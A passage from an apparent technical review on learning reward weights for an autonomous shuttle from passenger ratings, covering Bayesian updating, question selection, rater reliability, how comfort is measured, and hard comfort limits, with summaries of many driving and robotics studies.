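One response is to compare ratings only with others from about the same time. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used recordings of 50 people who had continuously scored agents from −1 to 1 in three video-game-like tasks. The same person often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. The method therefore takes ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and compares all 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it records no preference. It then trains a reward function on the preferences. This works as long as the person's standard stays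 roughly constant for five seconds at a time.

Reward functions trained this way led to better policies than those trained on the raw scores, provided the person had given good feedback. Pooling all the evaluators' reward functions was more reliable, and in the harder tasks the resulting policies beat those trained on a reward designed by experts.

Ji and Chen attribute the inconsistent scores to changing expectations, saying that people reward exploration early on and demand results later. Their plots group similar situations and colour them by score but don't show when each score was given, so lapses of attention could produce the same pattern. The dog experiment is better evidence that standards change, because it controlled what people saw beforehand. The remedy should help in either case, but it loses the main advantage of ratings, because preferences between moments in five seconds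 of terrible driving don't reveal that all of it was terrible.

A rating interface can also be designed to help people keep their standards steady. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows each new trajectory beside four that the user has already scored. Two have the closest predicted returns to the new trajectory, and two follow the most similar path. The user can revise the old scores at any time, so someone who has become stricter can apply the new standard to earlier behaviour. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy for pressing a button with a simulated robot arm. The trial involved only one task and two or four people (both numbers appear in the paper), so it is at most weak evidence that showing earlier trajectories helps.

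## Revising the weights from one round of ratings to the next

RbRL and R4 fit a reward function to the ratings so far. A shuttle that keeps learning in service also needs to measure how certain that function is, to decide whether another question is worth a passenger's time. A Bayesian learner does this by assigning a probability to each candidate set of weights. After the passenger rates a drive, the learner updates these probabilities, and the shuttle plans its next merges with the revised weights. The learner then picks the behaviour to show next, and the cycle repeats.

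### Three possible passengers

The update follows Bayes' rule:

P(w | rating) ∝ P(rating | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before the rating. P(rating | w), the likelihood, is the probability that a person with those weights would give that rating. The learner multiplies the two for every candidate w, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

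Suppose the learner considers just three sets of weights and starts by treating them as equally likely. It assumes that returns below 0.5 are bad, returns from 0.5 to 0.6 are neutral and higher returns are good. It also allows for mistakes, so a passenger gives the matching class with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. The three merges from the earlier example then have these returns and expected ratings:

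| Weights (progress, comfort, fairness) | A: pushes in | B: waits smoothly | C: brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress first: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.73, good | 0.61, good | 0.34, bad |
| Comfort first: 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.46, bad | 0.80, good | 0.36, bad |
| Fairness first: 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.38, bad | 0.76, good | 0.64, good |

The passenger rates A bad and B good. Someone who puts progress first would do this with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and someone who puts comfort or fairness first would do it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dividing by the total of 1.36 gives probabilities of 0.06 for progress, 0.47 for comfort and 0.47 for fairness. The learner has almost ruled out progress, but it can't tell comfort from fairness. More ratings of A and B would not help, because comfort and fairness predict the same ratings for them.

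They disagree about C. If the passenger rates C good, the probabilities become about 0.01, 0.11 and 0.88. If the passenger rates it bad, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10.

Three candidates are too few for real use. For the passenger in the earlier example whose weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, C is worth 0.57, so the accurate rating is "neutral". None of the three candidates predicts that rating, so it has a probability of 0.1 under each and the beliefs stay the same. Practical systems therefore use a fine grid of candidates or a continuous range.

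Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, ran the full cycle of driving, scoring and revising the weights for a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car starts with equal weights on speed, motion sickness and gentle acceleration, and drives for up to a minute at a time while a monitor records the passenger's emotion score. After every few drives, the learner compares pairs of drives, treats the one with the higher average score as preferred, and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the weights. The average of those beliefs becomes the new set of weights. The car's planner can use them immediately because it replans the next ten seconds of driving every quarter of a second.

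The passengers were three programs, each tested at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. The average emotion score improved in seven of the nine cases. An emotion score is in effect a rating, but Mo and colleagues reduce it to pairwise preferences, which loses information, as described earlier.

### Choosing what to show next

Rating B gave the learner no information, since all three candidates predicted a good rating. A question is useful when the likely candidates predict different answers. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) choose questions by expected information gain, which measures how far the answer will shift the learner's beliefs on average. When the candidates have probabilities of 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, the expected gain is 0.45 bits from showing C, 0.11 bits from showing A again, and zero from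 showing B.

Merge D from the earlier example, which pushes in smoothly, would be as informative as C. It is worth 0.64 to a passenger who puts comfort first and 0.44 to one who puts fairness first, so the expected information gain is again 0.45 bits. But on a real road, C would throw the passenger against the seat belt and D would cut in front of another driver, and information gain doesn't account for either harm.

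Ames and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, faced this problem with three people walking in a powered exoskeleton, where a bad gait can hurt. Their learner combined ratings with comparisons and concentrated its queries on gaits it predicted would be safe and comfortable. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which describes the same experiments, reports that most of the predicted ratings were within one class of the person's actual rating. A margin of one class is forgiving if the scale is short, but these people were judging how a gait felt to their own bodies, which is closer to a passenger's situation than rating a video of a walking figure.

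Some selection rules are cruder than information gain. Mo and colleagues pick pairs of drives for which the predicted preference, averaged over the learner's beliefs, is closest to even. This rule gives the same score to a pair for which half of the candidate sets of weights predict one answer with 90 per cent probability and half predict the other with 90 per cent probability, and to a pair for which every candidate rates the two drives equally. The answer provides about half a bit of information in the first case and none in the second.

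A question can also give information about the weights that doesn't change what the agent should do. B is the best of the four merges whether a passenger puts comfort or fairness first, so as long as the shuttle can wait smoothly, it doesn't need to ask which matters more. The answer matters when the road leaves only C and D, because D is then better for a passenger who puts comfort first and C for one who puts fairness first.

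Starting from data that is easy to obtain can also reduce the number of questions. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) tunes the weights of a driving planner on a rough numerical objective before asking for any preferences. A method that used preferences alone needed about 10 to 15 drives to reach the same quality. The comparison used a known objective in place of a passenger, and the benefit of this initial tuning depends on how closely the rough objective resembles what the passenger wants.

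### Changing priorities without retraining

A planner can use new weights immediately, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning is normally good at maximising only the reward function it was trained on. Retraining it after every few ratings would be slow. The usual solution is to make the weights an input to the policy, alongside the sensor readings. Each training episode uses a random set of weights, both in the reward and as an input, so the policy learns to behave under many different priorities. After training, changing the input weights is enough to change the policy's behaviour.

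Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*, trained a wheeled robot with a policy that takes seven numbers as input. Some are reward weights, such as the penalty for getting too close to others, and some are physical limits, such as top speed. They compared this policy with nine others, each with one fixed setting, in three simulated environments. The adaptable policy scored higher in 12 of the 27 comparisons, so a single network performed roughly as well as the nine fixed ones. The differences were often large in both directions, which suggests a lot of chance variation.

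To find a good setting for delivering drinks in a café, the learner used 100 pairwise comparisons answered by three robotics researchers and two user-experience designers. For each comparison, it paired a setting that it predicted people would like with one that was promising but uncertain, so few questions involved clearly poor settings. The participants preferred the final setting to random ones in 27 of 30 simulated comparisons and in 28 of 30 comparisons between videos of a real robot.

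These impressive numbers come from a comparison with random settings, which are easy to beat, and the five judges were the same people who had trained the learner. They had also agreed beforehand that the robot should move at walking speed, rarely change direction and keep its distance from people. The experiment therefore shows that 100 answers are enough to find a setting that matches a stated description, but it is weaker evidence about objectives that people can't describe.

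In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated household robot with five objectives, including speed, exploration and safety. They froze the trained policy and estimated only the five weights. They checked the estimates with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. After 50 pairwise comparisons, the similarity to weights chosen by experts was only 0.36. Assuming equal weights, without any comparisons, would have given a similarity of at least 0.45, whatever weights the experts had chosen.

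Pairwise comparisons also gave the most lopsided estimates of all the methods tested. This is probably because Hwang and colleagues look for the single set of weights that best fits the answers, and when there are few answers, the best fit is often extreme. Averaging over all the plausible weights, as a Bayesian learner does, would have kept the estimate nearer the middle. Comparing groups of trajectories worked much better, with a similarity of 0.94 after 25 comparisons between groups of two. However, when five people judged whether the robot's behaviour suited the intended scenario, they chose the right trajectory only 55 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

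The same approach works for driving style, at least in simulation. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained one policy that takes weights for comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness. Raising the comfort weight significantly reduced jerk, but the car completed only 57 per cent of its route on average, and no passenger judged whether the low-jerk driving was more comfortable. The robot in *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2024) also has an adjustable weight for how closely it imitates a demonstrated way of moving. This weight can control a style that nobody has written as a formula, although a program supplied the demonstrations in their tests.

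A few weights may still miss much of what makes someone's driving recognisable. In *Drive My Way* (2026), evaluators found that a policy with weights as input matched individual drivers less well than one that used a learned numerical summary of each driver's profile. The gap was larger for drivers who were not in the training data. The comparison covered only two drivers from the training data and two new ones, so it is weak evidence that the features were too few.

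### How far to trust a rating

The learner in the shuttle example assumed that passengers choose the matching class 80 per cent of the time. If it had assumed 98 per cent, the same ratings of A, B and C would have cut the probability of "comfort first" to 1 per cent instead of 11.

Suppose the passenger does put comfort first and rated C good by accident. Under either assumption, one later rating of "bad" for C would cancel the mistake and restore the tie. But showing C again has an expected gain of only 0.06 bits for the overconfident learner, compared with 0.21 for the more cautious one. The overconfident learner therefore has little reason to show C again, and it drives by the wrong weights in the meantime.

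In the exponential choice model, β describes the rater's reliability. Many researchers set it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if a passenger picks a merge whose true reward is 0.2 lower than the alternative's, the model gives that choice a probability of 12 per cent at β = 10 but 0.005 per cent at β = 50, so one mistake at the higher value can nearly eliminate the correct weights.

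They conclude that a designer who is unsure of β should guess too low rather than too high. A low guess can do harm even if the person never errs, although part of their argument is that the true reward function will then still be among those that fit best. For example, a passenger with equal weights prefers B to A by 0.23, and at β = 10 the model gives this choice a probability of 91 per cent. Under fairness-first weights, the gap is 0.38 and the probability is 98 per cent, so the wrong weights fit better. A low β favours the weights that separate the options most widely. Their simulations support the advice better than the proof does, since underestimating β did much less damage than overestimating it.

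Guessing β too low can also lead a learner to ask poor questions. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative type of feedback when people are reliable, and comparisons are the most informative when they are not. In one simulation, people were much more reliable in comparisons than in demonstrations, and a learner that assumed β = 1 for both chose its questions badly and learned less.

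In another test, seven people gave demonstrations by navigating a grid, and also compared paths through it. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β separately for each type of feedback improved what the system learned from demonstrations, and it helped most when the system could choose which type to request. Separate estimates made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

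The researchers measured β by giving participants a known reward function and counting how often they departed from it. This is possible with coloured squares on a grid, but passengers can't adopt someone else's sense of comfort. For ratings, a designer could instead show a passenger the same clip twice and see how often the rating changes. This would reveal random errors, but a passenger who misjudged something the same way each time would appear reliable.

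### Ratings combined with other feedback

Bayes' rule makes it easy to combine several kinds of evidence. If the passenger also presses a stop button, the learner multiplies its beliefs by the likelihood of that press. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) does this for ratings, pairwise comparisons, demonstrations and stops. Its neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state, rather than a few weights, and the variance represents uncertainty about that reward. Training balances how well these rewards explain the feedback against how far they differ from the starting beliefs. The designer doesn't have to decide how many ratings one demonstration is worth, because that follows from the likelihoods.

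Their model of ratings is the ordered logit, a standard one in statistics:

P(class k) = F((ψₖ − R)/s) − F((ψₖ₋₁ − R)/s)

R is the return, ψₖ₋₁ and ψₖ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class, F is the S-shaped logistic function, and s is the amount of noise in the person's judgement. Baur and colleagues leave out s, which amounts to measuring returns in units of the noise. The network learns the boundaries, which need not be evenly spaced.

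Unlike the fixed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, this model accounts for how close a return is to a boundary. Merge A has a return of 0.46 for a passenger who puts comfort first, which is only just in the "bad" class, and 0.38 for one who puts fairness first. With s = 0.05, the first passenger rates it bad with probability 0.69 and the second with probability 0.92. The ratings "A bad, B good", which left comfort and fairness tied under the fixed probabilities, now give comfort 0.43 and fairness 0.56.

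The model of stops is closer to the idea of regret. The person is more likely to press the button as shortfalls from optimal behaviour accumulate, though older shortfalls can count for less. A ride without a stop is therefore also evidence, since it suggests that nothing went badly wrong.

Baur and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments with simulated feedback. In the results below, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward function scores 100.

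| Environment | Ratings only | Demonstrations only | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 41 | 80 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 59 | 95 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 60 | 47 | 95 |
| Acrobot (a swinging two-part arm) | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| CartPole (a balancing pole) | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 57 | 116 | 94 |

Ratings alone were enough for two of the tasks but fell well short in the other four. The combination of feedback types came first or within two points of first in every environment except LunarLander, where demonstrations alone did clearly better. But the combination also had more feedback. When the researchers held the total amount constant, a single informative type often beat a mixture on the grids, while mixtures did at least as well on the other tasks. A mixture is still the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know in advance which type will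 be informative.

The tests with faulty feedback support the warning about reliability. Extra noise in the ratings did not lower the combined score on the cliff or sparse-reward grids. But when the demonstrator was less reliable than the learner assumed, the score fell from 100 to 38 on the cliff grid and from 100 to 50 on the sparse-reward grid. The learner treats each demonstration as a long series of choices, so trusting one too much does a lot of damage. The method also doesn't yet use its uncertainty estimates to choose what to ask.

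### Adjusting weights from performance figures

A language model can also revise the weights without human judgements. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a summary of how a simulated racing car had performed, along with the weights used so far. Over five rounds of revision, o3 proposed new weights and the researchers trained an agent with them. A human expert did the same job from the same kind of summary.

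| Successful laps | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 12.4% | 73.6% | 62.0% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 80.4% |
| Human expert | 0.0% | 13.6% | 66.0% | 86.8% | 93.6% | 26.0% |

This worked because the goal was to finish laps quickly without leaving the track, and the summaries reported speed, lap completion and time off the track. For a comfortable ride, someone would first have to decide which statistic measures comfort, and passengers can't specify that. Neither the language model nor the expert watched the car drive, so they could not have noticed a problem that the figures didn't show.

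The expert's last revision of the weights presumably looked like an improvement, but the agent trained on them ran out of time in 52 per cent of its attempts. Learning from ratings carries the same risk, because training on better weights can still produce a worse policy. A shuttle operator would want to test each new policy before retiring the old one.

### When no fixed weights fit

All the Bayesian examples so far assume that the passenger has a single, fixed set of weights. Hwang and colleagues and Mo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. But the same passenger might be happy to let others pass on Sunday and furious about it on Monday morning. If C gets "good" on one day and "bad" on the other, the two ratings cancel exactly in the shuttle example, and the learner treats a real difference between situations as noise. Mo and colleagues suggest giving older answers less influence,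 which would help with a gradual change of taste but not with a weekly pattern, which would require weights that depend on the situation.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give a more basic reason why fixed weights can fail. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In some situations people sometimes reward one and sometimes the other, and in some they never reward breaking the rule. An agent with fixed weights chooses the task with probability

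σ(θ_T·u_T − θ_C·u_C), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here u_T is how much the task is worth, u_C is how much the rule matters, and θ_T and θ_C are the weights. If θ_T is above zero, a valuable enough task pushes the probability that the agent chooses it towards 1, even where people never approve. If θ_T is zero, the agent ignores the task's value and chooses the task at most half of the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

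The shuttle has the same weakness. With fairness-first weights, pushing in scores 0.46 lower than smooth waiting on comfort and fairness combined. Progress has a weight of 0.2, so pushing in scores higher overall once its advantage on progress exceeds 2.3. That can't happen if progress is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can if the engineers measure it in minutes saved and the queue is long.

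Brennan and colleagues also worked through an example with 144 situations, in 60 of which people never reward breaking the rule. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each policy's choices were from the frequencies with which people rewarded them, so a lower score is better. The best possible fixed weights scored 0.074. A policy that counted which action people had rewarded in each situation scored 0.005 after 20,000 rounds. It overtook the fixed weights after about 1,260 rounds, or about nine per situation.

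The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the counting policy kept a separate record for each of the 144 situations, while the fixed policy had two numbers. In a new situation, the counting policy falls back on its starting assumption, whereas weights at least give a reasoned guess. The example also has an abrupt boundary where the rule becomes absolute, which a weighted sum of the two stakes can't represent. A neural reward model could, and so could a weighted sum with an extra feature marking where the rule applies. The score comes from a model in which many copies of the agent face the same situation, people reward the same action for all of them, and only the copies that chose it survive. The share of copies choosing each action should then match how often people reward it. If passengers approve of pushing in one time in five, the shuttle should push in at random in a fifth of merges,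 which nobody wants.

These objections don't remove the basic dilemma, because a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty. Designers often deal with it by not letting users change how much weight safety gets. Surmann et al. and de Heuvel et al. give collision avoidance a fixed weight. Mo et al. do the same and add a separate program that overrides the planner when it predicts a collision or a departure from the road. The program was active during 1.6 per cent of the learning period, and the car had no collisions in the experiments with the full system.

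Passengers can have absolute limits, though. One of the simulated passengers in that study, Zoey, enjoys speed until her motion sickness reaches 1 on a ten-point scale, when her score drops from at most 1 to −1,000. The motion-sickness penalty already rises steeply just below that level, but Mo and colleagues still report that their weighted objective has trouble with such thresholds. A hard rule would suit Zoey better if the designer knows her limit. But Brennan and colleagues point out that a built-in prohibition can't adapt if it is wrong. For example, a shuttle that is never allowed to push into a queue could wait for hours if nobody lets it in.

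## Comfort as a learned objective

The engineers in the shuttle example simply gave each merge a comfort score. On a real vehicle, they would first have to decide what to measure. Aledhari, Rahouti and colleagues (2023) report in *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* that the field has no standard definition of comfort, and that some researchers define it as the absence of discomfort.

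### Three meanings of comfort

People use "comfort" to mean at least three things. The first is low physical disturbance, which means little acceleration, vibration, or the slow swaying that can eventually make passengers sick. The second is feeling safe, which depends on things like the gap to the car ahead and how fast it is closing. The third is being at ease with the vehicle's manner, for example whether it drives considerately and predictably. Merge D, which pushes in smoothly, is physically comfortable, but it might frighten a passenger who sees how small the gap is.

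Fear can cause discomfort without any physical motion. Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, tested 28 people twice, a year apart, in a stationary simulator. Participants pressed a lever to show how uncomfortable they felt as their car closed in on a slower truck. The car came within 9.2 metres of the truck in the first year and within 2.7 metres in the second. Reported discomfort rose substantially, although nobody could feel the braking. The smaller gap is the likely cause, because average discomfort hardly changed on a city route that was identical in both years.

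van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, kept the motion almost constant and changed the scene. Their 32 participants sat in a moving simulator and turned a knob to report comfort while the car stopped at a stop sign, with or without a pedestrian crossing. Apart from the length of the wait, the pedestrian made no difference to the car's motion. In a calm driving style, it made no difference to comfort either. In a more dynamic style, the pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort.

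The effect of a vehicle's manner is harder to isolate. Peng's doctoral thesis (2024) compared recordings of a defensive and an aggressive human driver with a more robotic style. Participants, including thrill-seekers, found the defensive style the most comfortable. But the three styles also differed in motion, so the ratings don't show how much manner matters by itself.

### Jerk and acceleration

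Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, measured in metres per second cubed. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes minimising jerk as a common way to make a planned route comfortable.

Suppose two shuttles accelerate forward, each with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³. The first shuttle's acceleration rises for 0.05 seconds to 0.4 m/s², and the second's rises for 0.25 seconds to 2 m/s². A formula based only on peak jerk gives them the same score, but passengers would feel a much stronger push in the second shuttle.

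de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, measured how people rate motions like these. They gave 23 people 136 short pushes in a moving simulator, and the participants, with their eyes closed, rated the discomfort of each push. For forward pushes with this peak jerk and a similarly abrupt shape, the typical participant's limit for "excellent" was 0.54 m/s², and "bad" ran from 1.49 to 2.15 m/s². The nudge would therefore count as excellent and the shove as bad.

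The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, using peak acceleration, jerk, direction and the shape of the push. The typical model explained 75 per cent of the variation in that person's ratings, and acceleration was the most important factor. Jerk had only a small effect, with higher jerk meaning more discomfort for six people and less for twelve. This is probably because, for a given peak acceleration, higher jerk means a shorter push. Some participants said the briefest pushes were over too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. The study didn't test the extreme jerk of an emergency stop, which may well be unpleasant for everyone.

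Engineers also use ISO 2631, an international standard for vibration. It averages acceleration over time, giving more weight to the frequencies people are most sensitive to. In the same experiment, this measure explained only 24 per cent of the variation for the typical participant. It predicts more discomfort at higher frequencies, whereas the participants reported less. The standard is meant for sustained vibration, so its poor fit to single pushes isn't surprising. Its verbal categories also overlap. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) calculated a value of 0.53 m/s² for a simulated swerve, which counts as both "a little uncomfortable" and "fairly uncomfortable".

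### How well motion predicts ratings on a road

Motion predicts comfort much less well when people can see the road. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 24 drivers experienced three driving styles on a simulated copy of a British road and rated their comfort from −5 to 5 on each of 24 sections. Eight measures of the car's motion and lane position explained 11 per cent of the variation in comfort. Accounting for differences between raters and driving styles raised this to 47 per cent.

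An increase of one standard deviation in sideways acceleration lowered comfort by 0.93 points, the largest effect. Higher forward jerk was again associated with slightly more comfort (0.34 points).

The 11 per cent isn't directly comparable with de Winkel and colleagues' 75 per cent. Peng and colleagues used the same coefficients for everyone, which hides differences in what people dislike. The route also had no sudden stops, so forward motion may have stayed within comfortable limits. None of the eight measures recorded the distance to another vehicle, which Beggiato and colleagues' truck experiment suggests is important.

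Studies with real vehicles also show that acceptable braking depends on the situation. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, Carlowitz, Madigan, Goodridge and seven other researchers (2026) drove 41 people around a test track in an automated vehicle that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². Passengers generally preferred the two gentler rates, but they accepted the hardest one when a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly. A reward function based only on deceleration would penalise that stop as heavily as a needless one at the same rate.

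In *Context-Dependent Assessment of Driving Dynamics and User Perception in Automated Driving*, Panzer, Strenge and colleagues (2026) found that people rated similar motion differently at roundabouts and intersections. However, the 24 people in the roundabout study rode in public traffic and the 20 in the intersection study rode on a test track, so the road layout may not be the only cause of the difference.

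### Comfort rewards written by hand

Most driving researchers write a comfort term themselves when they train a policy, usually a penalty on acceleration, jerk or steering, rather than asking passengers for ratings. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no agreed standard for these terms, and nine of the papers they reviewed left comfort out. Without a comfort term, training rewards smooth driving only when it helps with another objective. The reviewers also warn that penalising hard braking, as two other papers did, may conflict with safety.

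Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, provide a typical example. When a passenger asks for a comfortable ride, the part of the reward for following another car is

2·f(time to collision) + 1.5·g(headway) − jerk²

Headway is the time gap to the car in front. The function f penalises a time to collision below two seconds, and g is highest at the headways that human drivers usually keep. If the passenger asks for a fast ride, the headway weight doubles to 3 and the jerk penalty disappears.

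Squaring the jerk makes one jolt of 2 m/s³ as bad as four jolts of 1 m/s³. This weighting is a design choice that passengers might well disagree with. The simulation also calculates jerk from one second to the next, so it would miss a jolt that ended within a second. Even *Drive My Way*, which adapts its reward to the user's instructions and the traffic, relies on experts to review the reward parameters.

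Some limits that researchers treat as comfortable look too generous. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) treats acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking of up to about 4 m/s² as comfortable. The typical participant in de Winkel and colleagues' study would have called a forward acceleration of 2 m/s² "bad" or "very bad", depending on its shape over time. Passengers in Carlowitz and colleagues' study generally preferred braking at 2.5 m/s² or less.

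Researchers often use similar formulas to check whether the trained policy is comfortable. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the best overall comfort for its own method, based on jerk and a motion-sickness formula. Yet two competing methods did better on one jerk measure, with 1.714 and 2.229 against 2.483. Without passenger ratings, it is hard to say which of these rides people would prefer.

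### What ratings add

A passenger's rating can reflect all three meanings of comfort, and nobody has to decide beforehand how much each one counts. But the learner's inputs also need to include whatever caused the rating. If they include acceleration and jerk but not pedestrians, the learner will attribute discomfort to the braking when it came mostly from nearly hitting someone.

Ratings can also reveal stable differences between people. Beggiato and colleagues found that the people who reported the most discomfort in the first year tended to do so again in the second. The rank correlation was 0.82 for the truck drives and 0.71 for the city drives, where 1 means the participants' order stayed the same. A shuttle could therefore reasonably keep a regular passenger's comfort weights for a year instead of relearning them.

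Pooling everyone's ratings loses these differences. When de Winkel and colleagues fitted one model to all their participants, it predicted slightly less discomfort at higher jerk. A shuttle relying on this model would get the direction of jerk's effect wrong for the six people who found higher jerk less comfortable.

### What ratings cost

A rating at the end of a ride doesn't show when the discomfort occurred. Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) point out in *TRUCE-AV* that questionnaires miss changes during a ride and suffer from memory bias. Their 31 participants instead used a lever to report discomfort continuously during two simulated drives of 11 to 12 minutes each, which makes it much easier to connect discomfort with a particular event. However, van Elburg and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which separate ratings on a smartphone were more repeatable and less biased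 than continuous pressing.

If the learner assigns a reward to every second of a 12-minute ride, it also has to infer 720 rewards from a single rating. The usual assumption that the rating reflects the sum of these rewards may be wrong too. Suppose a passenger judges a ride by its worst moment, and so rates one hard stop worse than ten gentle ones. The learner can explain this by making the penalty for a hard stop 12 times the penalty for a gentle one. But then it will predict that 20 gentle stops are worse than one hard stop, and this passenger would disagree.

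Motion sickness causes a further delay. In the model that Mo and colleagues use, sickness builds up from conflicts between the motion people sense and the motion they expect, and depends on whether they look outside, look inside or close their eyes. A bend that is fine after two minutes might be unbearable after twenty. A learner given only the latest minute of data would attribute the discomfort to the last bend, so it also needs an estimate of how much sickness has already built up.

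A lack of reported discomfort is also ambiguous. Seven of Beggiato and colleagues' 28 participants never pressed the lever on their first city drive, and four of them didn't press it a year later either. They may have been completely comfortable, or they may not have bothered to report mild discomfort.

Reading comfort from a passenger's face doesn't seem to work well, although it would avoid the need to ask. Of the 24 participants whose faces van Elburg and colleagues could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction when the pedestrian crossed. The software classified eight of the nine who did react as "happy". A model that combined the car's motion with skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, matched the reported discomfort well. But skin conductance also responds to workload and motion sickness, so the cause of a high reading is unclear.

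People have to sit through uncomfortable rides while the system learns their preferences. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) starts from a model of how people drive, which in simulation made learning faster and the rides during training more pleasant.

### Comfort as a limit on actions

Designers can avoid many of these problems by forbidding uncomfortable motion. In *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a driving policy chooses from 91 combinations of acceleration and steering rate every tenth of a second. The simulator first works out which commands would keep the car's forward and sideways acceleration and jerk within set limits. It then spreads the 91 options across a range of permitted commands, so the policy cannot choose a forbidden one.

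The options have to move because sideways acceleration depends strongly on speed. For a car with wheelbase L, speed v and steering angle δ, it is roughly

v² · tan(δ) / L

Doubling the speed therefore cuts the permitted value of tan(δ) to a quarter. If the simulator kept a fixed set of commands and capped the excessive ones at the limit, many of them would become identical at high speed, and the policy would lose fine control of the steering.

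Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested policies on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes, with no limits, with "aggressive" limits based on the extremes of human driving, and with tighter "normal" limits based on what seated passengers tolerate.

| Limits | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% |
| Aggressive | 96.89% | 1.65% |
| Normal | 92.73% | 2.27% |

The limits eliminated almost all violations, but collisions more than tripled. The unlimited policy is a somewhat unfair baseline, because it avoided some crashes with manoeuvres that no passenger would accept, with jerk reaching about 46 times the aggressive limit. The two limited policies are easier to compare, and the tighter limits still raised collisions by more than a third. Rothenhäusler and colleagues attribute this to weaker braking and acceleration, and note that a designer can choose looser limits. A designer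 could also lift the comfort limit when a crash is likely, which would fit Carlowitz and colleagues' finding that passengers accept hard braking for a pedestrian who appears suddenly.

A hard limit is better when the vehicle can measure the quantity at every step and hardly anyone would accept exceeding a certain value. It works before any passenger has given a rating, and no amount of progress can outweigh it.

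Learned weights are better when the right amount depends on the passenger or the situation, or when choosing among behaviours within the limits. The policy with aggressive limits spent about 74 per cent of its driving time accelerating forward or braking at rates beyond the normal range. It never broke the rules, but many passengers would have found the ride rough. Limits on acceleration and jerk also don't stop a car from smoothly approaching within 2.7 metres of a truck, or from making someone sick through a long series of gentle bends.

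Rothenhäusler and colleagues regard limits and rewards as complementary. For the shuttle, this could mean setting a fixed limit near the extremes of human driving, with an exception for emergencies, and learning weights for everything milder from each passenger's ratings.

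## Fairness as a learned objective, and raters who disagree

A passenger can judge comfort by how the ride feels, but fairness also depends on how the shuttle treats other people. When the shuttle pushes into a queue, its passenger gains time and the drivers behind lose it, but usually only the passenger gives a rating. Fairness also depends on what the shuttle did earlier. Refusing to let a car in seems reasonable if the shuttle has just let in three others, but rude if it has let in none. Claure (2024) points out in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* that robots make such decisions continually, unlike an algorithm that decides once on a loan application. Claure adds that most research on human-robot interaction pairs one robot with one person, who then has nobody to compare their treatment with.

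### Equal shares, equity and a guaranteed minimum

Suppose a robot hands out 20 parts to two workers. Ana earns the team 6 points with each part, and Ben earns 2.

| Rule | Ana's parts | Ben's parts | Team points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most points | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 10% | 18 | 2 | 112 |
| Equity | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 80 |
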